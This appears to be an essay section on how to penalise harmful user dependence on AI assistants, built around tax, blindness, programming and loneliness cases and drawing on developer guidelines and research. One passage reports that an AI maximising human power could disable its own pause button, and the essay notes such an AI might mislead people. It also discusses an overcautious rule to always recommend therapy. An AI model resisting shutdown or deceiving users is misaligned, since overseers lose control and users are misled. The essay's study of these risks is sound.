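An honest and reliable assistant can still leave its owner vulnerable if the service ends. Suppose the tax assistant drafts correct returns for ten years. It never misuses the owner's trust, and her trust never exceeds its reliability, so neither a penalty on misuse nor one on the trust gap would apply. By then she has forgotten how to prepare a return, and her accountant has retired. If the developer closes the service in March, she will struggle to file on time.

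A penalty on harmful dependence is meant for this case. It applies if, on reflection, she would not endorse her reliance on the assistant, or if she could not manage if it failed or turned against her.

### Reliance that people would endorse

The first test appears in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave. Anthropic accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude can supply it. That changes if she has said she wants to improve her own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support.

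Anthropic therefore discourages Claude from fostering excessive engagement or reliance against a person's genuine interest. It doesn't object to frequent use or handing over a whole task. The tax owner's reliance would be acceptable by this standard as long as she was content to have handed over the work.

OpenAI's rule on emotional reliance covers less. AllSides (2024) reported that OpenAI saw users forming emotional relationships with the voice version of GPT-4o during testing. OpenAI also acknowledged that an assistant that completes tasks and remembers details makes "a compelling product experience" and may lead people to depend on it too much. That acknowledgment is close to premise 2, and it comes from a company that sells an assistant.

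In October 2025 OpenAI began to treat emotional reliance as a safety risk. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trained its default model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT, and clinicians helped define unhealthy attachment. OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer undesired responses, but that range covers sensitive mental health conversations in general. It also measures the model's replies, so it can't show whether anyone became less attached. A rule against exclusive attachment would not affect the tax owner, who has no feelings about her assistant. More broadly, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that responses should aim to benefit the user, not to increase revenue or time in the product when that does the user no good.

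It is hard to say how much satisfaction users lose through such limits. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o. Critics had called one version of the model borderline sycophantic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that its users revolted, partly because they found the newer model cold. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, or about 800,000 people if that share applies to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. But OpenAI was replacing a whole model, so nobody can tell how much of the anger was about limits on attachment.

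### Who does the reflecting

A developer can't observe what a user would endorse on reflection, and the obvious substitute, the user's rating of the conversation, is unreliable. Sharma and colleagues looked at rated conversations with Claude that showed signs of actual harm. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those in which users had come to believe something false got more than average. Ratings can therefore reveal dependence that people already regret, but they may favour dependence that rests on a mistake.

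A developer would do better to ask the owner early, outside the conversation, and with the relevant facts in front of her. At the start, she can decide whether she minds losing the ability to prepare a tax return. Ten years later, she might endorse her reliance mainly because relearning the skill would take months.

People will differ on which kinds of dependence they would reject, so part of the penalty should probably be adjustable. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. An offer to explain each tax return would be a sensible default, because an owner who didn't want it could switch it off. Dependence that she couldn't undo is a better candidate for a fixed rule, since changing her mind later wouldn't help.

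A heavy penalty on emotional reliance could also teach an assistant to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. Anthropic worries that Claude might generalize this way if it followed a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that didn't serve the person. An assistant trained with the penalty might likewise recommend a therapist to anyone who mentions a bad day.

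### What people could do without the assistant

The second test requires some measure of what a person can still do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, offer one as part of a proposed objective for AI. AUP measures the agent's abilities and penalizes changes in them. Heitzig and Potham instead reward the AI for the power that people have, which they calculate as

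power = log₂ Σ *Cᵢ*².

*Cᵢ* is the person's chance of attaining goal *i* if she tried. Someone who is sure to attain whichever of eight goals she picks has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, each with two different possible outcomes, gives 0 bits because each of the four outcomes has only a 50% chance if chosen.

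The AI never tries to find out which goal a person actually has. It adds up power across people in a way that protects those with the least, and it also takes people's future power into account. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a revised objective from a list of conditions. One condition is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should count as an improvement.

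The 2025 version was tested in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated person and her goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The test is a proof of concept, with one simulated person and no advice or trust involved.

This objective would not penalize the tax owner's trust in itself, and might even reward it, because her free evenings let her pursue more goals. But the AI would have little reason to avoid making her dependent if it expected to keep helping her. To correct this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume that at every step there is a small chance it will stop working.

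A simplified version of their formula shows how this could change the AI's behaviour. With one person, one moment and the simplest parameter values, the AI prefers the option with the lowest average of 1 divided by the number of goals that person can attain. Suppose the AI can do everything for the owner, so that she can attain eight goals while it works and only one if it fails. It could instead keep records that any accountant could use and have her prepare an occasional return herself. This takes some of her time, so she can attain seven goals while the AI works, but four if it fails.

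If the AI is certain that it will keep working, it does everything for her, because 1/8 is less than 1/7. With a 5% chance of failure, the averages are 0.169 for doing everything and 0.148 for the more cautious service, so it chooses the cautious one. It switches when the assumed chance of failure passes about 2.3%. Under the cautious service, she loses one of her eight goals while the assistant works but keeps three more if it fails.

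Heitzig and Potham also suggest having the AI assume a small chance that it will become permanently corrupt and start working against people's power. Good records and an accountant on call would protect the owner if the assistant disappeared, but they wouldn't help her notice a false figure in a return she files unread. She would need to read the returns or have them audited, so preparing for a corrupted assistant could bring back some of the checking she had been glad to give up.

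Neither suggestion has been tested. Heitzig and Potham say only that the first should prevent policies that make people depend too much on the AI, and they describe their belief that such an AI would teach people useful skills as an intuition.

Their formal result about dependence is less reassuring. They analysed an AI that can enable or disable its own pause button. The AI has a reason to leave the button enabled, because being able to pause it is a form of power for people. But it also expects people to lose power while it is paused, and the more its help is worth to them, the more they lose. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI left the button enabled only if it put the chance of her pressing it at each opportunity below about 1 in 11. Their approximation implies that doubling that 10-bit difference would roughly halve the threshold.

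Dependence could therefore give an AI with this objective a reason to resist being switched off, even though the objective is only about human power. This strengthens the case for the failure assumption, which should lead the AI to keep that difference small. But the objective couldn't replace the first test. Heitzig and Potham think such an AI might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them attain more goals, and many people would reject being misled this way if they knew.

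### How rare severe dependence is

A penalty limited to harmful dependence would not affect most use if such dependence is rare. Sharma and colleagues also rated reliance and dependency in their sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using the scale below.

| Level | What the conversation suggests about the user |
|---|---|
| None | Uses the AI as one resource among many and functions normally without it |
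| Mild | Checks with it habitually or feels uneasy without it, but still copes |
| Moderate | Has difficulty functioning without it and is distressed when it is unavailable |
| Severe | Cannot get through the day without it |

Severe reliance appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000 but fewer than one in 300. The researchers grouped and summarized 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. That would be about 0.26% of the sample, although the grouping may have left some out. In severe cases, people consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even to decide whether to shower or eat first.

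Suppose 0.26% of conversations involve harmful dependence and the penalty makes the assistant half as useful in each of them. The average loss is then 0.13%. If a detector caught 90% of these conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of all the others, it would flag about 1.2% of conversations, four in five of them ordinary, and the average loss would rise to about 0.6%. By comparison, the owner lost between 8% and 39% when she had to check every tax answer.

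These estimates are probably too low. Some of the severe cases ran to 300 exchanges or more, so they account for a larger share of use than of conversations. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, and much dependence doesn't show in a single conversation. The owner sends her tax figures once a quarter and expresses no distress, so she would probably score "none" even if she had no other way to file.

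The rate also depends on the kind of use. Sharma and colleagues estimated how often conversations had at least a moderate potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A penalty aimed at these harms would barely affect programming. But the researchers don't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself, so the low rate for software development isn't evidence that programmers are keeping their skills.

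In conversations that users had chosen to rate, these harms and the conditions that go with them, including dependence, became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. For example, more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude.

### Three hard cases

A blind woman uses an assistant to describe photographs, street signs and package labels. She would readily endorse this. But if the second test means that she must be able to read a label when the assistant stops working, she fails it, and the assistant would be penalized for giving her help she needs.

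The penalty should cover only the options that the assistant has caused her to lose:

charge = max(0, *B* − *F*)

*B* is the power she would have today if she had never used the assistant, and *F* is the power she would have if it stopped working today. Suppose she could attain four goals without it, or 2 bits, and can attain sixteen with it. If it stopped and she went back to four, the charge would be zero. If the neighbours who used to read her post had stopped doing so, she might be left with two goals, or 1 bit, and the charge would be 1. The assistant could avoid this charge by making sure she still had someone to call.

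She could also be harmed if the assistant acted against her, because she can't see when a description is false. Withholding descriptions would be a bad remedy. She could check important ones against another company's system and ask a pharmacist about medicines. Penalizing misuse addresses this danger more directly than penalizing dependence.

A programmer might delegate so much that she can no longer code unaided. If she builds websites and has no wish to go back to coding herself, her reliance passes the first test. It may also pass the second, since another assistant could take over within a day, unless it runs on the same underlying model and fails at the same time. If she maintains insulin pump software, the same loss of skill is far more serious, because she can't tell a safe change from a dangerous one.

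She could keep her skills by doing some of the work herself. If a finished task is worth 10 to her and doing it unaided takes 6 units of effort, doing one task in ten unaided lowers her average value per task from 10 to 9.4, or 6%. Whether one in ten is enough would depend on the skill. For a trainee, *B* has to include what she would have learned by now without the assistant. Otherwise, if the assistant kept her from ever learning to code, that would not count as a loss.

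The hardest case is a lonely man who talks to an assistant every evening. If he has stopped calling his friends because the assistant is easier company, he has lost friendships he may not be able to get back, and the penalty applies. If he had no friends to begin with, he has lost nothing by talking to the assistant, and a penalty that made it colder would only make him lonelier. Among the conversations with moderate or severe reliance that Sharma and colleagues studied, about a quarter involved people whose other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the rest involved people who had some support, with gaps that the AI filled.

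A developer could therefore penalize the assistant for discouraging other relationships and leave its warmth alone, which is close to Anthropic's guidance on emotional support. But the man might know all the facts, still have a few friends, and decide after thinking it over that he prefers the assistant. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others, and they don't treat deference as harmful in itself. His dependence would then pass the first test, but it could still fail the second because a company can retire the model he talks to, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Long notice before a retirement would give him time to find other company without making the assistant less useful in the meantime.
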